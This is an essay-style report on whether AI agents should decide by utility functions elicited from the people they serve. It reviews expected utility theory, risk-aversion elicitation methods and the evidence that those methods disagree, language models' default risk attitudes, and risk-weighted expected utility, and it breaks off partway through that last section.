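# Should Artificial Agents Decide by Utility Functions Elicited from People?

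## Utility, risk attitude and the case for using elicited functions

Economists and decision analysts commonly describe a person's attitude to risk by asking the person to choose between gambles and then looking for a mathematical function that would produce the same choices. The function gives every outcome a number, called its utility, and the function's shape shows how much average gain the person will give up to avoid a spread of good and bad results. Economists use such functions to explain and predict what people do and to recommend what they should do, as Stefánsson describes in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*.

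A newer idea is to have a machine use the function to make decisions. Software now trades in financial markets, drives cars and negotiates on people's behalf, and the results of its decisions are rarely certain. Its designers have to decide how it weighs a safe, modest result against a better but riskier one. They could question the person the system works for, fit a utility function to the answers, and have the system pick the option that function ranks highest. From here on, "the person" means the human the system decides for, and "the agent" means the system.

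### How preferences become numbers

A lottery, in this field, is any option that comes with a list of possible outcomes and a probability for each. A raffle ticket is one, and so is an operation that succeeds 99% of the time. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EU = p₁ × u(x₁) + p₂ × u(x₂) + …

According to expected utility theory, a rational person prefers whichever lottery has the higher total.

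Utilities come from comparisons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone choosing a holiday who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Her ranking doesn't show whether Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. To find out, we can offer her a lottery that pays either Cardiff or Amsterdam, and raise the chance of Cardiff until she finds the lottery exactly as good as a certain trip to Bangkok. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 75%, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. The numbers 1, 4 and 5 would work equally well, just as the same temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

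This works only if her preferences hang together, and in 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out what that requires. Their conditions are usually given as four axioms:

- **Completeness.** Of any two lotteries, she prefers one or finds them equally good.
- **Transitivity.** If Bangkok is at least as good as Amsterdam, and Cardiff at least as good as Bangkok, then Cardiff is at least as good as Amsterdam.
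- **Continuity.** If one option lies between two others in her ranking, some mixture of the outer two is exactly as good as the middle one.
- **Independence.** Replacing one prize in a lottery with a prize she likes at least as much, and changing nothing else, never makes the lottery worse for her.

The usual defence of transitivity is that someone who breaks it will pay to trade in a circle. She gives up a little money to swap one holiday for another, then accepts two more swaps, and ends up with her original holiday and less money. People accept a small risk of death when they cross a road to pick up a £10 note, so continuity is more plausible than it can sound when one of the outcomes is death. Independence is the most disputed of the four axioms, because many people break it in well-known experiments and see nothing wrong with their choices.

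Completeness fits the agent better than it fits the person. Poole and Mackworth's *Foundations of Computational Agents* (2023), a textbook of artificial intelligence, defends it on the ground that an agent must act, and by acting it ranks one outcome above another whether or not anyone intended a ranking. A person answering questions does not have to act. The economist Robert Aumann objected in 1962, in a passage that Stefánsson quotes, that some of the lotteries are so hypothetical that a person may have no honest answer. A function fitted to the person's other answers still ranks every lottery, including those about which the person had no view.

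Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy the axioms exactly when there is a utility function such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. That function is unique apart from its zero point and unit. Someone who satisfies the axioms need not calculate expected utilities, but her choices look as if she did. Because the zero point and unit are arbitrary, two people's functions are not enough to determine which of them would gain more from a trip to Cardiff. This makes the functions harder to use for an agent that serves several people at once.

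### Risk aversion, with one example worked through

When outcomes are sums of money, the shape of a person's utility function reflects her attitude to risk. If each extra pound adds less utility than the one before, she is risk averse. She will turn down a 50-50 bet to win or lose £5,000, because the loss would take away more utility than the gain would add, and she will still turn it down if the prize rises slightly. A risk-neutral person's utility function is a straight line, so only the average payment matters to her. For a risk-seeking person, each extra pound adds more utility than the one before.

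The certainty equivalent of a lottery is the sure amount a person finds as good as the lottery. If someone finds a coin toss for £100 or nothing as good as a sure £40, her certainty equivalent is £40. The toss pays £50 on average, so she is willing to give up £10 on average to avoid the risk.

To turn answers into a curve an analyst has to assume something about its general shape. A common choice is the constant relative risk aversion form:

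u(x) = x^(1−r) / (1−r)

Here x is the amount of money and r is the coefficient of relative risk aversion, the one number that the analyst has to estimate. With r at 0 the curve is straight. With r at 0.5, doubling the amount of money makes the next pound worth about 29% less. (At r = 1 the formula would divide by zero, and the logarithm of x takes its place.)

Now take a choice between a sure £100 and a 50% chance of £300, with nothing otherwise. For any r below 1 the utility of nothing is zero, so the expected utility of the gamble is half the utility of £300. The certainty equivalent is the amount whose utility equals that half, and solving for it gives

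certainty equivalent = £300 × 0.5^(1/(1−r))

The person should take the gamble if this is more than £100. It equals £100 when 1−r is ln 2 / ln 3, so r is about 0.37.

| r | What the gamble is worth | What the agent picks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £150 | the gamble |
| 0.30 | £111 | the gamble |
| 0.37 | about £100 | either |
| 0.41 | £93 | the sure £100 |
| 0.50 | £75 | the sure £100 |

So an agent working with r = 0.30 gambles, and one working with r = 0.41 does not. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) cites well-known experiments in which Charles Holt and Susan Laury found risk aversion centred on the range from 0.3 to 0.5. The tipping point, 0.37, falls inside that range, so for this choice the agent needs to know which side of it the person is on, not just that people are on the whole somewhat cautious.

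The formula also makes assumptions that nobody asked the person about. It makes the choice depend only on proportions, so whoever takes the sure £100 over the chance of £300 must also take a sure £100,000 over the same chance of £300,000. Once r reaches 1, any lottery with some chance of paying nothing is worth nothing, however large the other prize. A person can also satisfy all the axioms without fitting the formula for any single r. One example is the person described in *Foundations of Computational Agents* who would rather have $300,000 than a coin toss for $1 million, but who prefers the toss to $275,000. Under the formula, those two answers imply an r between 0.42 and 0.46. The same person wants a 73% chance of the million before giving up a sure half million, which implies an r of about 0.55.

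### Predicting, advising and deciding

An elicited function can serve three purposes, and it may be good enough for one but not for another.

An analyst who wants to predict what a person will do needs a model that matches the person's behaviour, mistakes included. If the person reliably misjudges small probabilities, the model has to reproduce that error. Prospect theory, which was built to fit how people actually choose, predicts human decisions better than expected utility theory does. *Foundations of Computational Agents* denies that this makes prospect theory the best theory for an artificial agent to act on, and it bases its own agents on expected utility.

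An analyst may instead want to advise a person. The analyst should then point out her blunders, and a forecast of what she would have done anyway is of little use to her. Stefánsson relays a complaint from philosophers of economics that if an adviser recommends an option because it has the highest expected utility, utility should be more than a summary of the choices the person was already inclined to make. Advice still has a safeguard, because the person can reject it.

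When an agent decides for a person, she loses the chance to refuse a choice based on a wrong estimate of her preferences. Suppose her true coefficient of risk aversion is 0.41, but the analyst estimates it at 0.30, which makes a gamble she would refuse look acceptable to her. A forecaster using that estimate gets one prediction wrong. An adviser recommends the gamble, and she declines. An agent takes the gamble before she hears about it, and she has a 50% chance of ending up with nothing.

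These purposes are easy to confuse because one experiment can involve two of them. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had a language model decide for real people by choosing between lotteries that could determine their bonus. But they scored the model on how often its choices matched those the person made separately, which tests prediction. The difference is often harmless, but this kind of score penalizes an agent for avoiding a mistake the person would have made.

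The question for the rest of this report is about deciding.

### Why some attitude to risk has to go in

The attraction of elicited functions starts from the fact that an agent cannot do without an attitude to risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues illustrate this with two diners, Nate and Kate. Both like a fashionable restaurant that takes no bookings more than twice as much as a mediocre one that does, and both put their chance of a table at the fashionable one at 50%. Nate tries his luck and Kate books the mediocre place. An assistant that knew only their tastes and the odds could not serve both of them well. (A strict follower of von Neumann and Morgenstern would say that Kate's utilities must differ from Nate's after all. For the assistant it comes to the same thing, since it needs some information that the restaurant ratings leave out.)

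An agent has some attitude to risk even if its designer doesn't specify one. Thoma points out in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* that the standard approach to building agents makes them risk neutral about whatever goals they have, and that it is contested whether rationality requires risk neutrality. A risk-neutral agent with money as its goal takes the 50% chance of £300 on everyone's behalf, including for people who would rather have the £100.

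Language models have a different kind of default, which may not have been chosen deliberately. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between pairs of investment portfolios, answering with a single letter. Each portfolio was described by its expected return and its standard deviation, which measures how widely returns spread around the average. From the answers, they estimated each model's penalty on spread, which would be zero for a risk-neutral chooser. This penalty belongs to a different formula from the one above, so its size can't be compared with r. All twelve models were risk averse, with penalties ranging from 0.0031 for Alibaba's Qwen 3 (8B) to 0.0114 for Mistral's Ministral 3 (8B).

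A gap of that size matters in practice. If one portfolio has a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10%, and another has a 10% return with a standard deviation of 30%, the fitted numbers imply that Qwen leans towards the second and Ministral towards the first. Someone who gave both models the same instruction could easily get a different portfolio from each, without having chosen either attitude to risk.

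This evidence has limits. The models answered without reasoning first, and Buchanan and Foster leave open whether the defaults survive longer deliberation. None of the twelve is among the leading models of late 2026. Adding a third, plainly worse portfolio also changed how strongly a model preferred one of the original two to the other, which should not happen if the preference is settled. But a different task supports the same conclusion. In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025), language models set reserve prices for auctions, the lowest prices the seller will accept. Instructions to seek risk raised the prices, while instructions to avoid risk left them close to those set with no instruction.

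A builder can also change the default. Buchanan and Foster retrained a small open model towards two chosen penalties, 0.0001 and 0.0045, and measured 0.000087 and 0.00456 on portfolios not used in training. Because builders can do this, keeping the default is also a decision, and they can't easily excuse it by saying they didn't choose it.

### The argument in five premises

This shows that somebody's attitude to risk must go into the agent, but not that it should be the person's or that a fitted curve is the way to put it there. To establish those two claims, a defender of elicited utility needs something like the following argument.

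1. Elicitation finds a stable attitude to risk, one that the person had before the questions and will still have after them.
2. The fitted function represents that attitude correctly.
3. The person would endorse the attitude on reflection.
4. It is the right attitude for the decision that the agent faces.
5. Whatever error remains is small enough to tolerate.

Therefore the agent should decide by the elicited function.

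Suppose we estimate r = 0.41 from a person's answers, and the agent therefore takes the £100. That could be the wrong decision for several unrelated reasons. Perhaps a different set of questions, or the same set a month later, would have given 0.30. Perhaps her attitude is stable, but no single value of r can describe it. She might look at her answers and decide that she had been timid or had misread the odds. Or she might stand by them for a single choice with her own £100, but not when the agent makes that choice for her every day or for a thousand other people. Better measurement would help with the first two problems but not the others, because the agent could measure her attitude exactly and still be wrong to act on it.

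A defender who thinks people are entitled to have their own attitude to risk followed, wise or not, can drop the premise about reflection and rest the case on autonomy. The case then depends more on the premise about the agent's decision, which has to hold even where the person is mistaken.

How much error is tolerable in an elicited utility depends on what the agent would otherwise do. An estimate of 0.41 that might really be 0.30 looks poor compared with the person's true preferences, but the realistic alternative is often a default that came with the software and was not based on anything the person said.

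## How a utility function is elicited, and whether the methods agree

The case for using elicited utility assumes that a person has an attitude to risk before anyone asks about it and keeps it afterwards. If so, two sound methods should give roughly the same utility curve for the same person, and so should one method used twice. Researchers have tested both predictions many times, and knowing exactly what they asked helps in judging their results.

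### Changing the money or changing the odds

In the certainty-equivalent method, the analyst fixes a lottery and asks for the person's certainty equivalent. Suppose the sums of interest run from nothing to £300. The analyst sets the utility of £0 at 0 and that of £300 at 1. Three questions then fill in the middle:

1. What sure amount is as good as a 50% chance of £300, with nothing otherwise? She says £93. The lottery has an expected utility of 0.5, so £93 must also have a utility of 0.5.
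2. What sure amount is as good as a 50-50 chance of £93 or nothing? She says £29, which therefore has a utility of 0.25.
3. What sure amount is as good as a 50-50 chance of £93 or £300? She says £184, which therefore has a utility of 0.75.

The analyst now has five points and can draw a curve through them. These answers fit the constant relative risk aversion form with r = 0.41.

In the probability-equivalent method, the analyst fixes the sure amount and varies the probability, as in the question about Bangkok, Cardiff and Amsterdam. If the person says that the chance of £300 has to be 50% to match a sure £93, then £93 has a utility of 0.5.

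Both methods assume that the person follows expected utility theory, treats a stated 50% as 50%, and answers without error. Having her rate each outcome from 0 to 100 would be simpler, but Wakker and Deneffe object in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* that such ratings have no theoretical link to choices between lotteries. Even someone who follows expected utility theory perfectly could give ratings that differ from her utilities.

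### The price list

People find it hard to name an exact point of indifference. Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, avoided the problem by giving people ten simple choices on one sheet. Each choice is between option A, which pays either $2.00 or $1.60, and option B, which pays either $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize is the same for both options, and it rises from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last in steps of 10 percentage points.

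Option A pays more on average in the first four rows, and option B pays more in the other six. A risk-neutral person therefore picks A four times and then switches to B. A risk-averse person switches later, and the row where she switches gives a range for r.

Take someone who picks A six times. In the sixth row the chance of the higher prize is 60%, and she would find the options equally good if

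0.6 × u($2.00) + 0.4 × u($1.60) = 0.6 × u($3.85) + 0.4 × u($0.10)

With the constant relative risk aversion form, this holds when r is about 0.41. She still prefers the safe option, so her r must be higher. The same calculation for the seventh row, with chances of 70% and 30%, gives an r of about 0.68. She prefers the risky option there, so her r must be lower. Her six safe choices therefore put her r between about 0.41 and 0.68.

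Holt and Laury gave the list to 212 people, mostly students. Most participants also answered versions with larger sums. The table shows the distribution of their choices at the original stakes and at 20 times those stakes.

| Safe choices | Implied r | Original stakes, paid | 20 times the stakes, hypothetical | 20 times the stakes, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | below −0.15 | 8% | 15% | 6% |
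| 4 | −0.15 to 0.15 | 26% | 29% | 13% |
| 5 | 0.15 to 0.41 | 26% | 16% | 19% |
| 6 | 0.41 to 0.68 | 23% | 25% | 23% |
| 7 or more | above 0.68 | 17% | 15% | 39% |

These ranges are wide for an agent's purposes. The choice between a sure £100 and a 50% chance of £300 depends on whether r is above or below 0.37, which lies inside the range for five safe choices. About a quarter of people at the original stakes fell into that range, so the list doesn't determine what the agent should do for them. Adding rows could narrow the range, but people's answers would have to be accurate enough to justify the extra precision. In the first list, 28 of the 212 people switched back from B to A at least once, which no value of r can explain.

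### Making the answers count

A person who has nothing at stake has little reason to think hard about her answers. Paying for every row would create a different problem, because she could balance a risky choice in one row against a safe choice in another. Holt and Laury instead picked one row at random after she had finished and paid her according to her choice in that row. Since only one row will count, she does best to treat each as if it were the only one. (This reasoning itself relies on the independence axiom, so it is less secure for people who break that axiom.)

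Certainty equivalents need a different arrangement. *Context matters* (Zhou and Hey, 2017) describes one, the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, named after the three researchers who proposed it in 1964. In one version, the person names the sum she finds as good as the lottery, and a computer then draws a sum at random. If the drawn sum is higher than the one she named, she receives the drawn sum. Otherwise she plays the lottery.

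The person who finds a coin toss for £100 or nothing as good as a sure £40 does best to say £40. If she says £50 and the computer draws £45, she has to play the toss when she would rather have had the £45. If she says £30 and the computer draws £35, she gets £35 in place of a toss that is worth £40 to her. Many people struggle to see why the honest answer is best, though, and a common complaint is that they ask too much when selling a lottery and offer too little when buying one.

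Real payment changes people's answers as well as their effort. Of the 93 people who answered Holt and Laury's list at 20 times the original stakes both hypothetically and for cash, 44 were more cautious with cash, 42 made the same number of safe choices and 7 were less cautious. The gap was wider at 90 times the original stakes, where the risky option paid either $346.50 or $9. The 18 people in that group made an average of 5.3 safe choices when the money was hypothetical and 7.2 when it was real. With real money, six of them avoided any chance of getting only $9.

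People who saw both high-stakes lists always saw the hypothetical one first, so the order could have influenced these results. Holt and Laury compared them with people who saw only one of the two lists and found no sign of an order effect. When people returned to the original small stakes at the end, their average number of safe choices was also almost the same as at the start.

Clatterbuck and colleagues expect that questionnaires used to set up agents, unlike most laboratory experiments, won't pay people according to their answers. Holt and Laury's results suggest that people underestimate how cautious they will be when a lot of real money is at stake, so an agent that relied on their hypothetical answers would take gambles with their savings that they would refuse.

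### The trade-off method

In all the methods so far, the analyst has to assume that people take stated probabilities at face value. Many don't. They may, for example, treat a small chance as larger than it is. In 1996 Wakker and Deneffe proposed a method in which the probability cancels out of the calculation, so it doesn't matter how the person perceives it.

The first test used years of life. Participants imagined that they had symptoms of one of two diseases, without knowing which, and needed an operation immediately. The common operation would give them 5 more years if they had the first disease and 6 if they had the second. A new operation would give them 2 years with the first disease and a longer period, Y, with the second. Each participant named the Y that would make the two operations equally good. The average answer was 11.3 years.

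The next question was the same, but with the participant's own answer in place of the 6 years. Participants now needed 17.0 years on average for the new operation to be as good as the common one. Two more rounds gave 23.1 and 31.5 years.

In every round the new operation costs the participant three years if she has the first disease, and she says how large a gain under the second disease would make up for it. Write p for the probability of the second disease, x₀ for the initial 6 years, and x₁ and x₂ for her first two answers. Her answers then imply that

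p × [u(x₁) − u(x₀)] = (1 − p) × [u(5) − u(2)]

p × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] = (1 − p) × [u(5) − u(2)]

The right-hand sides are identical, so the step from x₀ to x₁ adds as much utility as the step from x₁ to x₂, whatever p is. If utility is scaled from 0 at 6 years to 1 at 31.5 years, her four answers have utilities of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The steps grow from 5.3 years to 8.4 on average, so later years add less utility than earlier ones.

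The method still requires her to treat the probability the same way in every question, but she can distort it and doesn't need to know it. Wakker and Deneffe gave their participants only a rough idea of how common each disease was. They also proved that the method gives the right utilities for people who follow the modern form of prospect theory, provided the outcomes are all gains or all losses and keep the same order from best to worst.

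The method has drawbacks of its own. It takes more questions, and each involves two gambles instead of the certainty-equivalent method's one. Of the 54 people in the life-years experiment, Wakker and Deneffe had to leave out 13, including five whose answers implied that they preferred fewer years to more. Richard (2022) points out in *The nature of heterogeneity in risk attitudes* that an error in one answer carries over into all the later questions, and that the method generally can't reward people for honesty. If the questions paid out real money, someone who realised that her answer would become a prize in the next round could profit by exaggerating it.

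### One person, several curves

If expected utility theory were true of people, all these methods would give the same function. Hershey and Schoemaker (1985) tested this directly in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*. They asked people for a certainty equivalent, the sure amount they considered as good as a gamble, and later asked what chance of winning would make the gamble as good as that amount, or they did this in the reverse order. Someone who says that a 50% chance of £300 is as good as a sure £93 should later say that the chance of £300 must be 50% to be as good as £93. Hershey and Schoemaker found serious inconsistencies in all four experiments.

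Probability distortion can't explain this. Both questions are about the same lottery and the same sure amount, so a person who always treats 50% as if it were 40% should still give matching answers. Hershey and Schoemaker also showed that random error can bias a utility function, but not in the pattern they observed. They favour the explanation that when the sure amount is fixed, people start to treat it as something they already have. People then see the lottery as a chance to gain or lose from that starting point, and become more cautious.

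Wakker and Deneffe's experiments show how large the differences can be. After the trade-off questions, they asked some of the same people for probability equivalents for the outcomes those questions had produced. They also repeated the exercise with imaginary investments. If the methods agreed, all the numbers in each row of this table would be the same.

| Utility by the trade-off method | Average by probability equivalents, life years | Average by probability equivalents, money |
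|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

An agent that advises on treatment might have to choose between a sure 11.3 years and a gamble with a 40% chance of 31.5 years and a 60% chance of 6 years. On the scale above, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.40. The agent picks the gamble if it uses the trade-off method's utility for the sure option, which is 0.25, but picks the sure option if it uses the probability-equivalent method's utility, which is 0.54.

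Certainty equivalents came closer to the trade-off results, implying somewhat more risk aversion for life years but not differing clearly for money. Wakker and Deneffe conclude that the trade-off method measured utility properly, while the other methods' results reflected people's attraction to certainty and their tendency to focus on whatever quantity they were asked to adjust. That is plausible, but all the outcomes were imaginary, and because the trade-off questions always came first, fatigue or practice may have contributed to the differences.

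Zhou and Hey compared four methods using real payment and many more questions. Each of their 96 participants completed 48 price lists, 80 separate choices between two lotteries, 54 problems based on the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, and 81 problems in which they divided tokens between two possible events. The researchers estimated r for each person and method under different theories of choice and shapes of curve. They left out 20 people for whom at least one estimate failed.

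Under expected utility with constant relative risk aversion, the median estimates were far apart. The last two columns show what each median implies for the choice between a sure £100 and a 50% chance of £300.

| Method | Median r | What the gamble is worth | What the agent picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price lists | 0.174 | £130 | the gamble |
| Becker–DeGroot–Marschak | 0.329 | £107 | the gamble |
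| Separate choices | 0.535 | £68 | the sure £100 |
| Dividing tokens | 1.054 | nothing | the sure £100 |

The people who looked most cautious by one method often did not look most cautious by the others, so subtracting a constant would not make the methods agree. The correlation between a person's r from price lists and her r from separate choices was only 0.04, even though a price list is just a set of such choices in order. The highest correlation between any two methods was 0.51.

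The choice of theory mattered much less than the choice of elicitation method. When Zhou and Hey kept the method the same and replaced expected utility with a theory that allows for distorted probabilities, the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.77 to 0.92. Designers may therefore have less reason to worry about which formula to fit than about which method to use.

Zhou and Hey suggest that the methods change how people think. Someone dividing tokens between two events can see that one would leave her with much less than the other, so she evens out the amounts. If so, there may be no single true r that the four methods measure with varying accuracy, which casts doubt on the premise that people have an attitude to risk before they are questioned. They advise measuring risk aversion within the decision for which it is needed.

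### More measures, and the same people later

Zhou and Hey's four methods all involve lotteries. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, used a wider range of measures. They had 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin spend a day completing 39 measures of three kinds. Some were self-reports about willingness to take risks. Others were tasks, most of them paid, such as choosing between lotteries or pumping up a simulated balloon that might burst. The rest were reports of how often people did risky things like smoking or gambling.

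Scores on the tasks had an average correlation of 0.08 with each other and 0.06 with the self-reports. Frey and colleagues also ranked everyone from most to least risk-taking on each measure and averaged each person's ranks. For the tasks, these averages were close to what random ranking would have produced. The tasks vary, and a balloon game may have little to do with utility for money, so the low average correlation is weaker evidence against lotteries than it first appears. Still, economists and psychologists have often treated such tasks as interchangeable.

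A person's results can also change over time. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined data on 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 people who had answered at least one of them more than once. They estimated each measure's reliability, which is the share of the differences between people that isn't random error. It was 0.61 for self-reported willingness to take risks and 0.25 for tasks. They also found little agreement between measures.

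There was less data for the tasks than for the self-reports, and it covered shorter periods. The tasks also covered only gambling, investment, insurance and work. But people might well use an agent in those areas, so a low figure there counts against the premise.

For an agent, it matters most whether questionnaire answers carry over to other decisions. In *Measuring Risk Attitudes for Strategic Decision-Making in a Collaborative Engineering Design Process*, Avşar, Stern and Grogan (2022) had 124 people answer eight lottery questions about engineering projects and then make 29 design decisions. In each decision, they could keep an existing technology for a sure 50 points or adopt a new one. The new technology paid 60 to 80 points if a computer-played partner also adopted it, and a different amount if the partner didn't.

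Avşar and colleagues predicted 62.2% of the decisions correctly by assuming that everyone was risk neutral. Adding each person's utility function from the questionnaire raised this only to 63.3%. They predicted 77.5% correctly when they inferred risk attitudes from the design decisions themselves.

The 77.5% is optimistic, since it comes from attitudes inferred from the same set of decisions. The predictions also relied on a particular rule for how people choose when the result depends on a partner, and that rule may be partly wrong. But the questionnaire was tested under conditions about as favorable as an agent's designer could hope for. It used the same points and engineering setting as the decisions, and people filled it in shortly before deciding, yet it improved the predictions by only about one percentage point.

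### How noise can look like a difference between people

Some of this disagreement comes from people answering carelessly or being unsure. Richard analysed an experiment in Moldova in which 139 people each made 70 choices between lotteries, with prizes of up to about a week's average salary. Five of the questions appeared twice, and people gave the same answer both times in only about 70% of cases. That rate is typical for choices of this kind, and choosing at random would give 50%. If a person picks the option she really prefers with the same probability each time, 70% agreement implies that this probability is about 82%.

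Slips like these can make identical people look different. Suppose a hundred people, all with an r of 0.41, fill in Holt and Laury's list. They find the two options in the sixth row almost equally good, so about half pick the safe one and half the risky one. Even if they make no slips elsewhere, half are assigned an r between 0.15 and 0.41 and the other half an r between 0.41 and 0.68. An analyst who took these results at face value would give the two halves different kinds of agent. If they all filled in the list again a month later, many would switch ranges. In Holt and Laury's own sessions, almost half the people who faced the high real stakes made the same number of safe choices in the first and last small-stakes lists, and about as many moved by one row.

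Noise can also bias results in one direction. Someone who ticks the ten rows at random makes five safe choices on average, and so looks slightly risk averse. With a different list, the same random ticking could make her look risk seeking. Lilleholt (2019), in *Cognitive ability and risk aversion*, reviewed 97 studies of choices about gains and found a weak tendency for people with higher cognitive ability to be less risk averse. Part of this link could arise because people with lower cognitive ability make more errors on tasks where errors look like risk aversion.

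Richard argues that much of the apparent variety in people's utility functions is noise. He fitted a model in which people could differ both in their utility for money and in how they treat probabilities. The model predicted people's choices just as well when he assumed everyone had the same utility function, but did much worse when he assumed everyone treated probabilities the same way. His participants were students and staff at one university, with an average age of 22, so their utility for money may have been unusually similar. If the result holds more widely, though, an agent that fits a separate utility curve to each user would be personalizing something that varies less between people than how they treat probabilities.

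A task's reliability can be low because people's answers are noisy or because people hardly differ from one another. In the second case, an agent could use the population average and do little harm.

Asking more questions makes a method's estimate more precise, because random mistakes tend to cancel out, but the estimate may still be wrong for the decision the agent faces. Zhou and Hey used between 48 and 81 problems for each method, and the methods still disagreed about who was cautious.

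### Asking people how willing they are to take risks

A defender of the premise can reply that economists have been using the wrong instrument. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite work by Thomas Dohmen and others, who asked roughly 22,000 Germans a single general question about how willing they were to take risks, on a scale from 0 to 10. The answers gave a fairly reliable picture of their overall willingness to take risks and helped predict what people did in experiments with real money. Answers about particular areas, such as driving, health and finance, correlated with each other at around 0.5.

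Frey and colleagues reached a similar view. The self-reports in their study had enough in common to suggest a general willingness to take risks, which also showed up in reports of risky activities such as smoking. This willingness had changed little in the 109 participants who were tested again after six months.

So there does seem to be something stable to measure, but part of the stability could come from how people see themselves. Someone who considers herself cautious may say so every year, whatever she does in between. The reports of risky activities could be affected too, since they came from the same people as the reports of willingness to take risks.

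Clatterbuck and colleagues advise against using hypothetical lotteries to set up agents. They prefer general self-reports and, where records exist, the person's past choices. For example, an investment agent could look at a client's past trades, which are the same kind of decision it will make for her, although the records may not show which alternatives she considered. If designers do ask people to choose between options, Clatterbuck and colleagues recommend broad questions about the area the agent will work in, in a form as close as possible to the real decision.

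They also sketch a system that first sorts people into five classes by their answers to the 0-to-10 question. A travel agent of this kind would get someone who answers 0 or 1 to the airport six hours before an international flight, and someone who answers 9 or 10 one hour before. The agent could then adjust to what each person does and says about travel, without applying what it learns to her health or savings.

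The drawback of this approach is that a score is not a utility function. Someone who answers 3 has not told the agent whether she prefers £100 to a 50% chance of £300, or how much she would pay for insurance. Somebody has to decide which actions are suitable for a 3. In the system that Clatterbuck and colleagues sketch, experts could label the possible actions from extremely safe to extremely risky, or the designers could derive the labels from data. Either way, it is largely the experts or designers, not the person, who determine how much average gain the agent gives up for safety.

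Researchers probably could not avoid this by giving a large group both the question and a set of lotteries and working out which r usually goes with each score, because self-reports and tasks are only weakly linked. With a correlation of 0.06, someone just cautious enough to score among the most cautious sixth of people would get an estimated r only 0.06 standard deviations above the mean. Almost everyone would end up with nearly the same r, so the conversion would remove the differences that made the self-report worth using.

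A defender can therefore keep a weaker premise, that people have lasting differences in their willingness to take risks. That supports giving a cautious person a more cautious agent. But the original argument requires a utility function precise enough to rank particular lotteries, and the methods that produce such functions give conflicting results.

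## Whether elicited utility measures value or attitude to risk

Even if a person's answers gave the same utility curve by every method and in every month, it wouldn't be obvious what the curve measured. Someone who takes a sure £100 over a 50% chance of £300 may do so because the first £100 would do her more good than the next £200. Or every pound may be worth the same to her, and she may dislike the risk of ending up with nothing. An analyst who assumes expected utility theory would draw a concave curve in both cases.

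### Two meanings of utility

Thoma distinguishes two readings of a utility function. On the formal reading, it is any set of numbers that reproduces a person's preferences between lotteries, provided those preferences satisfy the axioms. The person's utility curve for money bends because she is risk averse, and it doesn't measure how much good each sum does her. On the substantive reading, utility measures how good an outcome is, or how far it achieves the person's goals, so the curve can bend only because each extra pound matters less to her than the one before.

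On the substantive reading, a rational person maximizes average value, so she may be cautious about money but never about value itself. Thoma calls caution about value "pure" risk aversion, and gives the example of an automated rescue centre with one team to send out. At one accident the team will certainly save one person. At another it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. If all lives count equally, a centre that maximizes average value must send the team to the second accident, even if the chance of saving three falls to 34%. Thoma expects many people would save the one person for certain, and she sees nothing irrational or immoral in that, at least when the choice is considered on its own and not as a policy for many such centres.

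On the formal reading, we can easily fit a utility function to these people, but we can't treat its numbers as the value of lives. Suppose the constant relative risk aversion form with r = 0.41 fits someone's rescue choices. Saving three people then has only 1.9 times the utility of saving one, so the second and third people together seem to matter less than the first, even though she may not believe that.

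This matters for agents because, as Thoma points out, their usual risk-neutral design presupposes the substantive reading. Designers score outcomes by how well they meet a set of goals, which for a self-driving car might be arriving quickly, using little fuel and avoiding accidents. If the designers take the scores from a person's choices between gambles, the scores may reflect her dislike of risk as well as how much she values the outcomes. If they ask her to score the outcomes without mentioning gambles, they leave out any pure risk aversion she has.

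The formal reading avoids the first mistake because it is a weaker claim. But Thoma's handbook chapter *Decision Theory* (2019) explains that, on this reading, someone whose preferences violate the axioms has no utility function to maximize. An analyst can still fit a curve to her answers, but an agent that follows it will sometimes go against her preferences, even if she made no mistakes in answering.

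### Risk attitude as a third ingredient

The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory that separates value from attitude to risk. As with the diners Nate and Kate, a person's desires and beliefs may not settle what she should choose. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak (2012) argues that the person must also decide how far the chance of something better makes up for the risk of something worse. Expected utility theory requires everyone to settle this by average utility, but Buchak denies that rationality requires it.

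Her alternative is called risk-weighted expected utility. For a lottery with two outcomes, where p is the probability of the better one, it is

REU = u(worse) + R(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)]

The person is sure of getting at least the worse outcome, so its utility counts in full. The possible improvement is multiplied by a weight between 0 and 1, which the risk function R assigns to its probability. (Buchak writes r, but this report follows Easwaran (2026), *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, in using R to avoid confusion with the coefficient of relative risk aversion.) R(0) is 0, R(1) is 1, and R never falls as the probability rises. If R(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If R(p) = p², a 50% chance of an improvement gets a weight of only 25%.

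With more outcomes, we rank them from worst to best and weight each step up by the chance of getting at least that far:

REU = u(x₁) + R(chance of x₂ or better) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + R(chance of x₃ or better) × [u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + …

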